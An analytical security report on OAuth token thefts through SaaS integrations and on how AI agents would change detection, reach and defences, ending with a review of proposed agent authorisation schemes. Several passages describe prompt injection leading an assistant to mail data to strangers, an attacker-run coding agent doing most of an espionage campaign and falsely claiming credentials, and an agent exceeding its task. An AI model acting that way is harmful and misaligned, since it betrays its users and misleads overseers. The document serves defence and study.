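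These four organisations may not be typical, and Obsidian has a commercial interest in showing that monitoring works. Its software raised alerts about the unusual activity, but Obsidian does not say when, or whether anyone acted on the alerts before the data was taken.

A fast investigation can also begin too late. In the Drift breach, a researcher at Obsidian Security searched the records of all its customers at once and listed the affected ones within 30 minutes. About two hours after the first public disclosure, Obsidian had also found that the attacker had reached Google Workspace. It told some customers they were affected after their vendor had told them they were not. But Google's investigators did not publish their findings until 26 August, eight days after the last known theft.

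Later precautions can make a breach look longer than it was. Klue replaced the credentials on 12 June, and Salesforce disabled Klue's application on 17 June. Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* (2026) describes the 17 June action as a step to stop unauthorised access, so a reader who took it as the end of the breach would count six days.

### Would a compromise of an agent last longer?

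#### Irregular traffic

Obsidian found five ways the attacker's use of Klue's tokens differed from the application's regular activity. The attacker sent requests from unfamiliar network addresses, labelled them as coming from a different program, and used an older version of Salesforce's interface. The attacker also requested a complete list of the record types in the account, then exported records on a scale that Klue's application never had.

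The last two changes would be less suspicious coming from an assistant. It might have a good reason to list the available data before answering a user's question, and summarising a year of complaints could involve thousands of records. The other three would still help reveal a thief using a copied token from somewhere else if the assistant normally ran on its maker's servers. They would be less useful for an assistant on a laptop, which connects from wherever its owner is.

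If the attacker works through the assistant itself, using a stolen login session or a planted instruction, all five may disappear. The company then has to judge whether the user wanted that particular action.

The claim that agents make misuse harder to notice is reasonable, but it has not been demonstrated for stolen tokens. No published investigation has found that an agent's irregular traffic delayed detection. Mittwald, the German web host, shut down its compromised tool server eight days after the attacker began exploiting it. Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens eight days after the attacker first entered Cloudflare's account. Two cases are too few for a comparison, but these do not suggest that attackers keep access longer in agent products.

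OpenAI took 54 days to record its agent's Medicare break-in. That delay is some evidence about agents that exceed their task when no attacker is involved, but it is little evidence of how quickly a smaller company would notice a misused assistant.

Obsidian points out that when an ordinary integration behaves oddly within one organisation, it looks like a misconfiguration or a developer testing something. A platform or security company that can compare many customers is more likely to recognise an attack. The maker of a widely used assistant could make the same comparison, at least for requests that pass through its own servers.

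#### Attackers who use AI to work faster

Exporting data in bulk does not require AI. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog, so the theft of 13.9 million records from organisation A needed at least 6,950 requests. Spread over 24 hours, that is one request about every 12 seconds, which an ordinary script can easily manage.

AI could save more time in the preparation, which took days at Cloudflare. Cloudflare later reported that the attacker used generative AI to find the valuable tables. If so, AI may have replaced knowledge the attacker lacked, but it did not make the theft quick. If an attacker could do the same preparation in an hour, even an alarm that took only a day would come too late.

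Vercel's chief executive suspects that AI sped up the attack there, but this is harder to assess because Vercel has not published the times of the attacker's steps. Trend Micro puts the whole attack at about two months and treats that as a sign that the attacker moved quickly between systems, but most of that time could have passed before the attacker entered Vercel or after they had finished there.

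The best-described case of an attacker using AI involved a different kind of intrusion. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, while the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the work.

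Anthropic first wrote that the agent made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still much faster than a person could work, but an ordinary script could match it. The agent also read the results and decided what to try next, which a script cannot do, and it did this for long periods without help. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, which slowed the attackers because they had to check its results.

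This is good evidence that AI can reduce the human work in an intrusion, although it comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used and which published little that outsiders could check. It does not show how long the same intrusions would have taken without AI. The campaign also did not start with tokens stolen from an integration vendor. Attackers have therefore been observed working faster in general, but it is still an inference that AI shortens the time between stealing a token and stealing data. The inference has become stronger since 2025 because current models can carry out much longer tasks.

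#### Records kept by the agent

Agents might also shorten investigations. An assistant's history may include the user's request, the material the assistant read and the actions that followed, whereas an ordinary service log usually contains only the actions.

AI companies have already had this advantage. OpenAI could tell the Australian government which kinds of files its agent had read and that the agent had created a test file. Anthropic could follow much of the espionage campaign because the attackers had run it through Claude. After noticing the activity, the company spent about ten days working out the campaign's extent. The records helped both companies understand what had happened, but OpenAI still did not discover its incident promptly.

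The assistant's records would be of little use after a theft like Drift's, because a thief who copies a token and connects directly to the mail service leaves no trace in them. The company would need logs from every service the token gave access to. Huntress, which had connected only Salesforce and Gong to Klue, got query logs from both to establish what the attacker had taken. It warned other victims that some services do not make such logs readily available, and that vendors may take hours to supply them. A company whose assistant connects to four systems might have to make twice as many requests and match times and user names across the logs.

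Gainsight's records went back one year, which was not far enough to explain the theft of tokens that were at least two years old. A company could keep its assistants' histories for longer, but these may contain parts of emails and documents, so an intruder would have more to steal.

### Would it reach further?

#### The claim of ten times as many victims

Obsidian Security's *UNC6395* (2025) states that attacks through integrations affect ten times as many companies as "traditional credential-based breaches". Further down, Obsidian makes a narrower claim, saying its research indicates that the Drift attack affected ten times as many organisations as earlier Salesforce breaches.

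Obsidian does not explain its method, list the earlier breaches or say how many victims they had. The article puts the number affected by Drift at over 700, which would imply about 70 victims of the earlier attacks. But 700 is an estimate of how many organisations were at risk, and The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by early September. Comparing 700 possible victims with 70 confirmed ones would exaggerate the difference, and a reader cannot tell whether Obsidian did this.

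The category of earlier breaches is also unclear. In the 2025 article, Obsidian includes phishing, deception of help desks and leaked credentials. In its June 2026 account of the Drift investigation, it says the earlier attackers persuaded employees to approve malicious applications. Those attackers also used OAuth tokens, which weakens the contrast with "credential-based" breaches. Unlike the Drift attackers, though, they had to deceive someone at each company.

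That difference is real and explains why one theft from a vendor can affect many customers with little extra effort by the attacker, but the number affected varies. Klue's breach had at least 15 victims, and Gainsight at first knew of only a handful of customers whose data was affected. The factor of ten cannot be checked and is not a sound basis for estimates about agents. It also leaves out how much harm each organisation suffered, which can be large even in a direct attack on one company. The insurer Allianz Life lost personal data on most of its 1.4 million customers in such an attack.

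#### One assistant, four systems

SaaS integrations, like agents, can have access to several systems. FINRA's *Klue OAuth Breach and Salesforce Data Exfiltration* (2026) lists nine services that customers could connect to Klue, but by mid-June affected customers had confirmed losses only from Salesforce and Gong. The number of systems a product can connect to therefore does not reliably predict what an attacker will take.

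An assistant makes it more likely that one person will connect several important systems. Suppose the furniture company has 50,000 customer records and its sales connector can read them all. One of its engineers has an assistant with access to mail, files, code and the customer records the engineer is allowed to see. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Sales connector | Engineer's assistant |
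|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1 | 4 |
| Customer records | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Emails | 0 | 20,000 |
| Files | 0 | 5,000 |
| Code repositories | 0 | 30 |
| Chance of finding a working credential for another system | 10% | 34% |

The assistant reaches more systems than the connector but far fewer customer records, because it has one employee's permissions and the connector has the whole company's. If the main danger is a leak of customer data, the connector is riskier. The last row assumes that each system has a 10% chance of containing a useful credential, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the four systems contains one is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The real chances would differ between systems and would not be independent, since people may paste the same password into an email and a file.

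If each vendor serves 100 such companies and keeps their tokens in a central store, the connector's store holds 100 tokens. If 20 employees at each company use the assistant, with four tokens each, the assistant's store holds 8,000. A thief who took all 8,000 would not get 80 times as much data as one who took the connector's 100, because colleagues can open many of the same files and records. But their mailboxes would mostly be different, and a few of the 20 might have much broader access than the engineer.

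Hasan Imam, Obsidian Security's chief executive, went further in an announcement of new products, saying that as agents link more applications, the blast radius of one compromised integration "grows exponentially". The announcement offers no measurements. In the example above, each added system increases the reach by whatever that system contains, which is not exponential growth. For growth to be exponential, each compromise would have to lead, on average, to more than one other. If every compromise led to two more, a single compromise would produce eight new ones at the third step.

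The attack on Context.ai and Vercel is the closest documented case. The attackers used one employee's token to reach the secrets of some of Vercel's customers, and those secrets could have opened further systems. Vercel has not reported how many did. The breach shows that an agent product's token can expose organisations that never used the product, but it does not establish a rate of growth.

#### Writing as well as reading

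In most known losses from integrations, attackers copied data. An assistant may also be able to send mail, edit documents and change code, so an attacker who controls it could do damage that continues after its token stops working. Neither Context.ai nor Vercel has described the attacker using the Vercel employee's token to change anything.

The evidence that an attacker can turn these abilities against the user comes mainly from tests. In AgentDojo and the later competitions, agents followed planted instructions to take actions as well as to read data. The success rates varied too much with the model, the attacker and the number of attempts to give a general figure for the added risk. Some ordinary integrations can also write data, such as a chatbot that creates sales leads, so the difference depends on the permissions a company grants as well as on whether the product contains an AI model.

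An attacker who can make changes, rather than only copy data, can also prolong a compromise. That is why Mittwald's customers had to look for added login keys even after the company had cancelled the stolen sessions.

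## Which defences worked in the documented breaches

Few of the precautions that vendors and investigators recommended after each breach have a documented result. Okta restricted which network addresses could connect to its Salesforce account, and this kept the Drift attacker out. It is the only known case in which a defence completely stopped the use of a stolen integration token. Revoking an application's tokens and making stored secrets unreadable limited some losses. Checking logs, searching the stolen data and replacing credentials helped only after a theft.

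### Address restrictions at Okta

Okta used Drift, and the attacker had its token, but Okta had restricted the token's use to approved IP addresses. When warnings about Drift appeared, Okta searched its logs and found what its chief security officer, David Bradbury, called a "short burst of attempts" from other addresses. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that the restriction blocked them all. It worked even though Okta learned of the attempts only afterwards.

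Zscaler, which the same attacker targeted, had no such restriction. It had stopped using Drift in July 2025 for unrelated reasons but gave itself until the end of August to retire the token, so that it could first check that nothing still depended on it. The attacker used the token before then. Salesforce warned Zscaler about a week after the thefts had ended. Zscaler revoked the token at once, but its chief information security officer, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that this "didn't really matter by that point".

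The comparison covers only two companies, but Okta's logs show directly that Salesforce refused the requests because of their IP addresses. The logs do not show whether the restriction would stop a more determined attacker. Bradbury thought a single script had tried all the stolen tokens and that the attackers "were not persistent".

Other Drift customers could have used the same defence. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Drift and Gainsight had published their applications' addresses before the attacks, and Salesforce lets customers restrict access to such a list. But Bradbury spoke of days and weeks of testing to set up the restrictions, and Okta also had to send its employees' traffic through a private network with fixed addresses. Many other SaaS providers do not offer address restrictions.

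Okta was also a Gainsight customer and says its controls "insulated" it from that breach too. But Okta does not report that the attackers tried its token, so the breach may not have tested its controls. The attackers' file contained only 285 tokens, and Okta's may not have been among them.

Elsewhere in the Gainsight breach, IP addresses helped detect the attack but didn't block it. Salesforce revoked the tokens because of requests from unapproved addresses, The Stack reported, but only four weeks after the attackers had first tested the tokens.

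### Cloudflare in 2023: four credentials left in place

In October 2023, an intruder broke into Okta's systems and obtained credentials belonging to some of its customers, including Cloudflare. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reported that Cloudflare discovered the resulting attack on 18 October and contained it without harm to customers' data.

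Cloudflare then meant to replace every exposed credential, but it missed four out of thousands because it wrongly believed they were unused, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas). All four belonged to programs rather than people. One gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, and another had administrative rights over the ticket system.

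An intruder began trying these credentials on 14 November, 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the first attack, and got into the Atlassian software the next day. The intruder read 202 wiki pages and 36 of about two million tickets, including material on how Cloudflare replaced its secrets and how it had responded to the Okta breach. They also viewed 120 code repositories. Cloudflare had replaced well over 99% of the exposed credentials, but the four it had not replaced were enough to let the intruder in.

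Other defences kept the intruder from going further. The intruder failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta account and its customer dashboard, and could not reach a server connected to a new data centre in São Paulo. One of the four credentials opened an AWS environment, but Cloudflare had separated it from customer data and its main network. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys (physical devices that staff need to log in).

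This was probably a harder test than the one at Okta, since Cloudflare believed a state was behind the intrusion and the intruder tried many systems over several days. Several defences worked together, so it is less clear how much each one contributed.

An automatic alert exposed the intruder on 23 November, eight days after they got in. It went off two minutes after they gave one of the stolen accounts more administrative rights, and Cloudflare disabled that account 35 minutes later. This was not enough to remove the intruder, who had also created a user account and installed a remote-control program, and who stayed active until the next morning.

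Cloudflare then replaced every credential for its live systems, more than 5,000. This avoided repeating the earlier mistake, because nobody had to decide which credentials were in use. The wider clean-up occupied much of its technical staff until 5 January.

Gainsight dealt with forgotten credentials another way after its own breach. Krempges (2025), in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*, told customers that Gainsight would disable any key to their Amazon storage last changed before 2025. A customer who still needs a disabled key soon notices. But for other services, Gainsight extended the deadline for replacing old keys to 13 February 2026, almost three months after the thefts.

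### Revoking all of an application's tokens

Revocation worked most clearly in the Gainsight case. By Gainsight's account, the attackers were using the working tokens from 16 to 19 November 2025. Salesforce detected them on 19 November and revoked the tokens of all Gainsight's applications. ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach* reports that Salesforce had announced the revocation by 20 November. The timing suggests that revocation interrupted thefts in progress.

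In the Drift breach, the stolen tokens were revoked two days after the last known theft. They still worked until then, so revoking them ended the thief's access, but Cloudflare and Zscaler had already lost data. In the Klue breach, an alert from Salesforce led to access being revoked the same morning, though probably too late to protect the four organisations whose timings Obsidian published.

Salesforce later disabled the applications' connections as well. Salesforce (2025) announced that it had disabled Drift's on 28 August 2025, eight days after the tokens stopped working. It disabled Klue's five days after revocation. These steps protected against a further compromise of either vendor but cannot have limited the thefts already known.

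#### What revocation cost Gainsight's customers

Revoking every customer's tokens also stops the legitimate application. Salesforce did not approve the reconnection of Gainsight's main product until 10 December, three weeks after cutting it off. HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk had suspended their own connections to Gainsight and restored them between 18 and 24 December. As a precaution, Google stopped people from logging in to Gainsight with a Google account, according to Krempges.

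A platform that acts on weak evidence could therefore interrupt thousands of people's work for weeks. But waiting for certainty gives an attacker more time to steal data, and exporting Cloudflare's support cases took only minutes. Revoking tokens quickly and reconnecting customers sooner would reduce both the theft and the disruption, although a platform needs some assurance that the vendor is safe before reconnecting anyone.

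Revoking the integration may also leave a thief's existing sessions open. Huntress advised Klue's other customers to consider ending all active sessions in the affected services.

### Secrets that nobody can read back

At Vercel, the attacker decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive". Vercel prevents anyone from reading back the value of a sensitive variable, though the customer's programs can still use it. Vercel named only the unmarked variables as compromised and told customers to replace those as a priority.

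The Vercel breach is useful evidence because it allows a comparison within a single attack, in which all the known losses were variables not marked sensitive. The evidence would be stronger if Vercel had said whether the attacker tried and failed to read the sensitive ones. Still, the design of sensitive variables avoids a weakness of ordinary encryption, which gave little protection at CircleCI or to Vercel's unmarked variables once an intruder could use the systems that decrypted the data.

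Customers had to mark a variable as sensitive to get this protection. Vercel has since introduced "stronger defaults" for environment variables but does not describe them in its bulletin. Making every new variable sensitive unless the customer opts out would protect people who never look at the setting.

Support tickets are harder to protect this way, because staff have to read them, but companies can search them for exposed tokens. Cloudflare did this only after the breach, when it found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen cases. If it had run the same search on new tickets every night and replaced any tokens it found, the attacker would have taken fewer working tokens.

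### Logs and regular replacement

The Drift attacker deleted the export job, but Cloudflare used the surviving logs to work out what had been taken and which customers to warn, although this did not recover any data. Huntress used query logs in the same way after the Klue theft.

After the Drift breach, Cloudflare also began replacing the secrets for its integrations every week. The attacker's main export had begun a little over four and a half days after the first login. If Cloudflare had already been replacing the credential the attacker used every week, the chance of a replacement falling within that period would have been roughly 65% (just over 4.5 days out of 7). For a theft completed in one day, as at Klue, the chance would have been about 14%.

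These figures hold only if the thief could not collect the new credential. The Drift attacker may have been able to, since the intrusion continued into September by Salesloft's dates. Replacing credentials regularly is more reliable against old copies, such as those of the Gainsight tokens, than against an intruder who is still inside the vendor.

### Multi-factor authentication and questionnaires

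Multi-factor authentication did not stop attackers who used stolen tokens, because it protects logins and they did not log in. It is still useful against stolen passwords. In 2024, attackers used passwords collected by infostealers to enter the accounts of dozens of customers of the data-storage service Snowflake. Okta says many of those accounts did not require a second factor.

Salesforce has nevertheless put much of its recent effort into human logins. It announced that from June 2026 it would require multi-factor authentication for all users, with stronger methods for administrators, and an extra identity check when someone exports a report. Customers with its security add-on also get a check on exports of more than 10,000 records. The export checks cover exports made through Salesforce's own pages, so they would not have stopped the Drift and Klue attackers, who used the interface meant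 for programs.

Security questionnaires, which companies send to vendors before buying from them, also did little. Salesloft had passed Zscaler's questionnaire and, Curry assumed, hundreds or thousands of others. A questionnaire can show that a vendor has a policy for storing tokens, but probably not that an old credential still works. Vercel did not send Context.ai a questionnaire because the company had not bought Context.ai's office suite; an employee had signed up for it.

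### Changes since the breaches, and whether attackers have tested them

#### Salesforce's limits on unapproved applications

In September 2025, Salesforce began blocking applications that a company has not installed, which addresses cases like the fake Data Loader. The later Gainsight and Klue breaches did not test this change, because customers had approved both products. The block has probably stopped some fake applications, but no published account describes a case.

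The limits also have exceptions. Salesforce created a permission that lets trusted users approve an application themselves when it has not been installed, and warned administrators to grant it sparingly. Three months later, while reconnecting its customers, Gainsight offered this permission as a temporary alternative for those who could not install its new package quickly. This was a reasonable way to restore service, but if an administrator forgot to remove the permission afterwards, that account could still approve an unknown application.

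#### Salesforce's rules for partners

Salesforce's rules for its partners' applications deal with stolen tokens more directly. Salesforce accepts each refresh token only once, expires it after 30 days without use, and rejects it if it comes from an IP address the partner has not listed.

These rules would probably have made the old Gainsight tokens useless. A token copied in 2023 would have been cancelled when Gainsight next used it, or would have expired if Gainsight never did. The address list protects less completely because it applies only to refresh tokens. A thief could still use a copied access token from an unlisted address until it expired, unless the customer had its own restrictions like Okta's.

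The Klue theft does not show whether the rules work, because Klue has not said whether its application had the new controls. The theft began on 11 June 2026, a month after the rules' published deadline, but partners were still introducing the controls. Lightico (2026), a Salesforce partner, told customers that enforcement would be complete by 25 June, and Docusign (2026), the electronic-signature company, expected to continue its rollout into early August.

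Salesforce had also announced that customers would have to restrict the IP addresses from which their users connect, which is the defence with the best record against stolen tokens. It now only recommends this, though it says it may require it later. Instead, it blocks connections from anonymising services and other addresses it considers risky. Such a block might not catch an attacker like the one in the Drift breach, who reached Cloudflare's account from ordinary cloud providers.

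#### Microsoft's monitoring

In July 2026, Microsoft described new monitoring for applications connected to Salesforce. It gives each application a risk score from 0 to 100, lists those with powerful permissions, and raises an alert when an application connects from a new address or requests a new kind of data. It also identifies applications that have been unused for a long time, such as 90 days.

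A 90-day limit would not have caught Zscaler's Drift token, which the attacker used less than two months after Zscaler stopped using Drift. It would also have missed most of the old Gainsight tokens, because the application was still in use. Reviewing tokens individually would have been more likely to find those.

The alerts could help shorten a theft, but only if somebody acts on them. In March 2026 the analyst Wes Miller wrote in *Defender Helps Discover and Remediate OAuth Attacks* that Microsoft's product could identify harmful behaviour by connected applications but not prevent it outright. The improved version was still a preview in June, the month of the Klue theft, according to Microsoft's release history (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has not reported that it stopped that theft or a later one.

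#### Klue and Vercel

Klue has banned personal access tokens for GitHub and moved to credentials that expire automatically. It also lets only approved automated jobs run on its code, and sends its logs to a central system that looks for anomalies. Salesloft stopped using personal access tokens after its own breach and announced this in September 2025, nine months before somebody used one to get into Klue. Klue could have learned from Salesloft's experience.

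Neither Klue nor Vercel has reported a later attack that tested its changes. Both fixed weaknesses that an attacker had used, which is a better basis for choosing defences than a general checklist. But Klue does not know how the attacker obtained the GitHub token, and Vercel has not explained every step of its breach, so other weaknesses may remain.

### The attempts nobody publishes

Companies usually publish an account of an attack when they have lost data, and have much less reason to when the attack failed. CyberScoop counted nearly 40 companies that had disclosed some involvement in the Drift breach, out of more than 700 that the attacker may have targeted. Okta had unusual reasons to publish an account, because its customers were asking whether it was affected and it sells products that protect logins and tokens.

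Okta's report shows that address restrictions can work, but not how often they do. Suppose that 70 of the 700 organisations had these restrictions. If only Okta published a success and the others said nothing about their settings, the public evidence would look the same whether the restrictions had stopped the attacker at all 70 or at only 35.

The same bias makes some other defences look worse than they are. Multi-factor authentication appears in these breaches mostly when an attacker got around it, because failed attempts to use a stolen password rarely become news. Salesforce could provide much better evidence by comparing customers with and without address restrictions, since it can see both the requests it refuses and those it accepts.

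### The same defences with an agent

The ranking below puts defences that stopped an attacker above those that only helped afterwards. Where two had similar results, the one with clearer evidence comes first.

| Defence | Best documented result | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Address restrictions | Kept the Drift attacker out of Okta's account | Work if the agent connects from a few fixed addresses |
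| Hardware keys and internal access controls | Kept the 2023 intruder out of Cloudflare's other systems | Work for systems the agent has no access to |
| Secrets that nobody can read back | No known loss of sensitive variables at Vercel | Work if the agent never needs to see the secret |
| Revoking all of an application's tokens | Apparently interrupted the Gainsight thefts | Works, but each connected platform must act |
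| Alerts from the platform | Led to revocation at Gainsight and Klue | Alerts about addresses work better than those about unusual requests |
| Logs, searches of stolen data and replacing credentials | Showed Cloudflare what it had lost and which tokens to replace | Work if they cover every connected service |

Address restrictions suit an assistant that runs on its maker's servers and always connects from the same published addresses. They are harder to apply if the maker moves its agents around a large cloud. Salesforce's list for partners allows 256 addresses in total. Salesforce also tells partners not to turn on the restriction for applications that complete sign-in on the user's device, as many desktop and command-line agents do. A company could send those agents' traffic through a private network with fixed addresses, as Okta does for its employees.

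Even a perfect address list stops only copied tokens. If a planted instruction misleads the assistant, or a thief uses the assistant through a stolen login session, the request comes from an approved address. Revocation still works in these cases once somebody discovers the problem. But an assistant connected to mail, files, code and customer records may need four revocations, and the Gainsight case suggests that the platforms would restore access on different dates. Reconnecting the assistant could also restart the problem if the planted instruction is still in the mailbox.

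Making secrets unreadable also works well with AI agents. A coding agent can publish a website without seeing its database password, because the hosting service supplies the password when the site runs. The protection is weaker if the agent can also change the program that uses the password. This defence does little to protect mail and documents, which an assistant has to read to be useful.

Microsoft's alerts for new kinds of data would produce more false alarms with agents. If 200 employees each gave an assistant 20 tasks a day, and one task in 100 involved a type of record new to the assistant, the company would receive 40 alerts a day without any attack. It could turn off the alert for assistants and rely on changes of address, but it would then miss an assistant that somebody had misled.

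Limits on who may approve an application have no documented success, but they would apply to agents in much the same way. If Vercel had required an administrator's approval for Context.ai's office suite, the employee could not have connected it alone. But the administrator would have had to judge the product without knowing what employees would later ask it to do. An approval given for making presentations could also cover a search of the whole mailbox if the scope allowed it.

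## Proposed ways of authorising agents, tested against the breaches

Address lists and quick revocation make up for a weakness in the tokens, which permit whole classes of action and usually work for anyone who holds them. Standards bodies and researchers have proposed changing the tokens, keeping them away from the agent, or deciding whether to allow each action separately.

Suppose an employee in the furniture company's accounts department asks an assistant to "send the March invoice to this client". The assistant has access to the shared files, the customer list and the mail service. Under ordinary OAuth, its tokens let it open any file the employee can open and email anyone. The mail service would accept a request to send the invoice to the client, but it would also accept one to send the whole invoice folder to a stranger, whether that request came from a thief with a copied token or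 from the assistant itself, misled by text planted in a file.

### Tokens that work only with a key

The IETF's internet standard *RFC 9449* ties a token to a private key that only the legitimate application holds. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the application must sign a fresh proof each time it requests a token or data. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar scheme for agents, in which the signature covers the type of request, its destination, the time and a number used only once, so an intercepted proof can't be used for a different request.

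The mail service would now accept the assistant's message and refuse the thief's, which lacks a valid signature. But it would not stop a misled assistant from sending the folder to a stranger, because the assistant has the key and can sign that message too.

How much this helps depends on where the key is stored. A thief can copy a key from a file as easily as the token next to it. A security chip or a separate signing service can prevent copying, but a hostile program inside the application may still be able to request signatures.

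### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Services often record an assistant's actions as the user's own. An on-behalf-of token lets them tell the two apart. The assistant presents its own credential and the employee's token to the authorization server, which issues a new token naming the employee in one field and the assistant in another. The mail log would then show that the assistant sent the invoice for that employee. The token doesn't block any action by itself, but the company could use it to restrict assistants to emailing existing clients while still letting staff email anyone.

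Otsuka and colleagues argue that OAuth suits agents badly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that one application passes the request to one service. An agent may act long after the person has left, and may hand parts of the job to other agents. A person's presence matters less than they suggest, since OAuth has long let applications such as the sales chatbot work unattended. Agents differ from those applications because nobody knows, at the time of consent, what an agent will later decide to do.

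An agent could instead ask for consent when it needs it. Under an existing standard called CIBA, the company's login system sends the request to the employee's phone, and the agent can do other work while it waits. South notes that the request can include details of the action. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents would make.

Authorisation is harder when agents hand work to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace a request back to the person who authorised it. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) proposes a token to which each agent adds a signed entry. For example, the employee lets the assistant read invoices and send mail, and the assistant gives a second agent only the permission to send mail. If the second agent tries to add back the permission to read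 invoices, the token fails verification.

Prakash's implementation rejected all 600 attack attempts in its tests. In a trial with several agents, it added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, so speed is not a serious objection. But unless one of the entries limited the recipients, a misled second agent could still write to the wrong person with a valid chain of signatures.

### Permission for one task

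Sharma and colleagues propose a system called PAuth, in which the user's request itself serves as the permission. Task-scoped authorisation, as they define it, permits exactly the operations needed to carry out the request faithfully and leaves no permission behind afterwards. An operation includes the values as well as the tool, so "send this file to this address" is different from "send mail". For the invoice, PAuth would work roughly like this:

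1. The employee signs the request, so that the assistant cannot alter it, and each service involved receives a copy.
2. Each service's own AI model translates the request into a short program. The model has no access to outside documents, so text planted in a file cannot mislead it.
3. Fixed rules, with no AI model involved, derive from the program the call that the service should expect. The mail service expects one message to the address in the client's record, with the March invoice attached.
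4. The customer list and the file service sign what they return. Each signature covers both the value and how the service produced it.
5. The mail service compares the assistant's call with the one it expects. If they differ, it asks the employee.

The method can also handle values that nobody knows in advance. In Sharma and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200, so Chase accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

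Values that an AI model has to find or write are harder to handle. If the client's address appears only in the middle of a document, the mail service cannot predict what the assistant will read there, so under PAuth the employee has to approve the address. A covering message written by the assistant would presumably need approval for the same reason. The assistant can avoid the separate approval for the address by finding it first and offering the employee a reworded request to sign, with the address highlighted. But if an attacker planted the address, the employee still has to notice that it is wrong.

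#### What the evaluation measured

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from the prompt-injection test AgentDojo. When the tasks' wording gave every necessary detail, PAuth allowed all 100 without asking the user anything. With the original wording, it allowed 71 and asked the user about the other 29. The researchers also made 634 calls that the tasks did not require, such as payments of a different amount or to a different account. They report that PAuth asked the user about all of them, which they count as blocking the calls.

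The comparison between expected and actual calls did well in this test. But the researchers chose the 634 calls themselves, whereas people in the competitions to mislead agents could adapt after each failure. The test also did not measure how carefully people answer the questions. Everyday requests are probably closer to the original wording, and at the rate for that wording, an employee who sets 20 tasks a day would get questions about roughly six. That is still far fewer interruptions than having to approve every call, since 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

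Each service pays for its own translation, at an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task depending on the AI model. For a company with 200 employees, 20 tasks per employee per day and four services, the total is $32 to $608 a day. Privacy also suffers, because every service reads the whole request. If an employee writes "Send the March invoice to the client we are about to drop", the mail provider learns that the company plans to drop the client, which the email itself would not reveal.

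### Vaults that use a credential for the agent

A token vault keeps the credentials and gives the assistant only a reference to them. To send the invoice, the assistant passes the reference to the vault, which either contacts the mail service itself or issues a short-lived token for that one call. A thief who copied the assistant's files would find no mail token, and the company could cut the assistant off by cancelling the reference.

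The vault would still send the invoice folder to a stranger unless it also checked what each request was for. It would also be another target for attackers, much like the central store of tokens that Arcade blames for the damage at Context.ai. A vault that never releases a token is safer than a database that anyone with access can copy, but an intruder who controls a program allowed to use the vault can still send requests through it.

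### Checks at the moment of each action

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call when an agent makes it. It treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, because a stranger's text can make the agent act with the user's authority. The system should therefore check what prompted an action as well as who authorised the agent. For example, the agent may email a client because an employee asked it to, but it should not email anyone because of a sentence in an old invoice.

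They identify two main gaps: enforcing such decisions while an agent works, and limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions. Sending one invoice is ordinary work, for example, but sending 500 of them one at a time could be a theft.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) suggest treating permission as a set of conditions to check at every request, in addition to the company's existing rules. For example, an employee might let an agent read a mailbox only from inside the company network. A fixed token cannot adapt this way after the authorization server has issued it.

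Company rules are usually less precise than PAuth because they do not depend on the task. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a $500 spending limit, which would let an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Similarly, a rule that assistants may send attachments only to clients would stop the email to a stranger but not an invoice sent to the wrong client.

#### When an agent acquires new access

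Agents can also obtain credentials they weren't given at the start. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a computer with read-only access. The payment is correct and the provider delivers, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. A spending limit would not detect this, or detect that the agent had kept a credential after getting a refund.

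Their system quarantines anything an agent acquires. It then queries the provider to find out what the new resource can do and checks whether the task allows it. The agent never receives the credential itself, and each later use needs a permit that works only once. If the assistant opened an account with a file-transfer service to send a large invoice, it could not use the account until the account had passed this check.

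In simulated cases, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container. But the guarantees hold only if agents go through the system every time they acquire or use a resource, and if the provider's description of the resource is trustworthy. The scheme doesn't cover providers that give a working credential directly to the agent.

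### What MCP required in July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and the rules below apply to remote tool servers that use it. Tool servers on the user's own computer should instead take credentials from that computer's environment, which gives little protection against an infostealer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds the rules on how to store tokens and how long they should last.

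| Measure | Status in the July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| Naming the tool server when requesting a token | Required |
| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Required |
| Passing the client's token on to the service behind the tool server | Forbidden |
| Storing tokens securely | Required |
| Replacing refresh tokens at each use | Required for applications that cannot keep a secret |
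| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Requesting only the scopes needed | Recommended |
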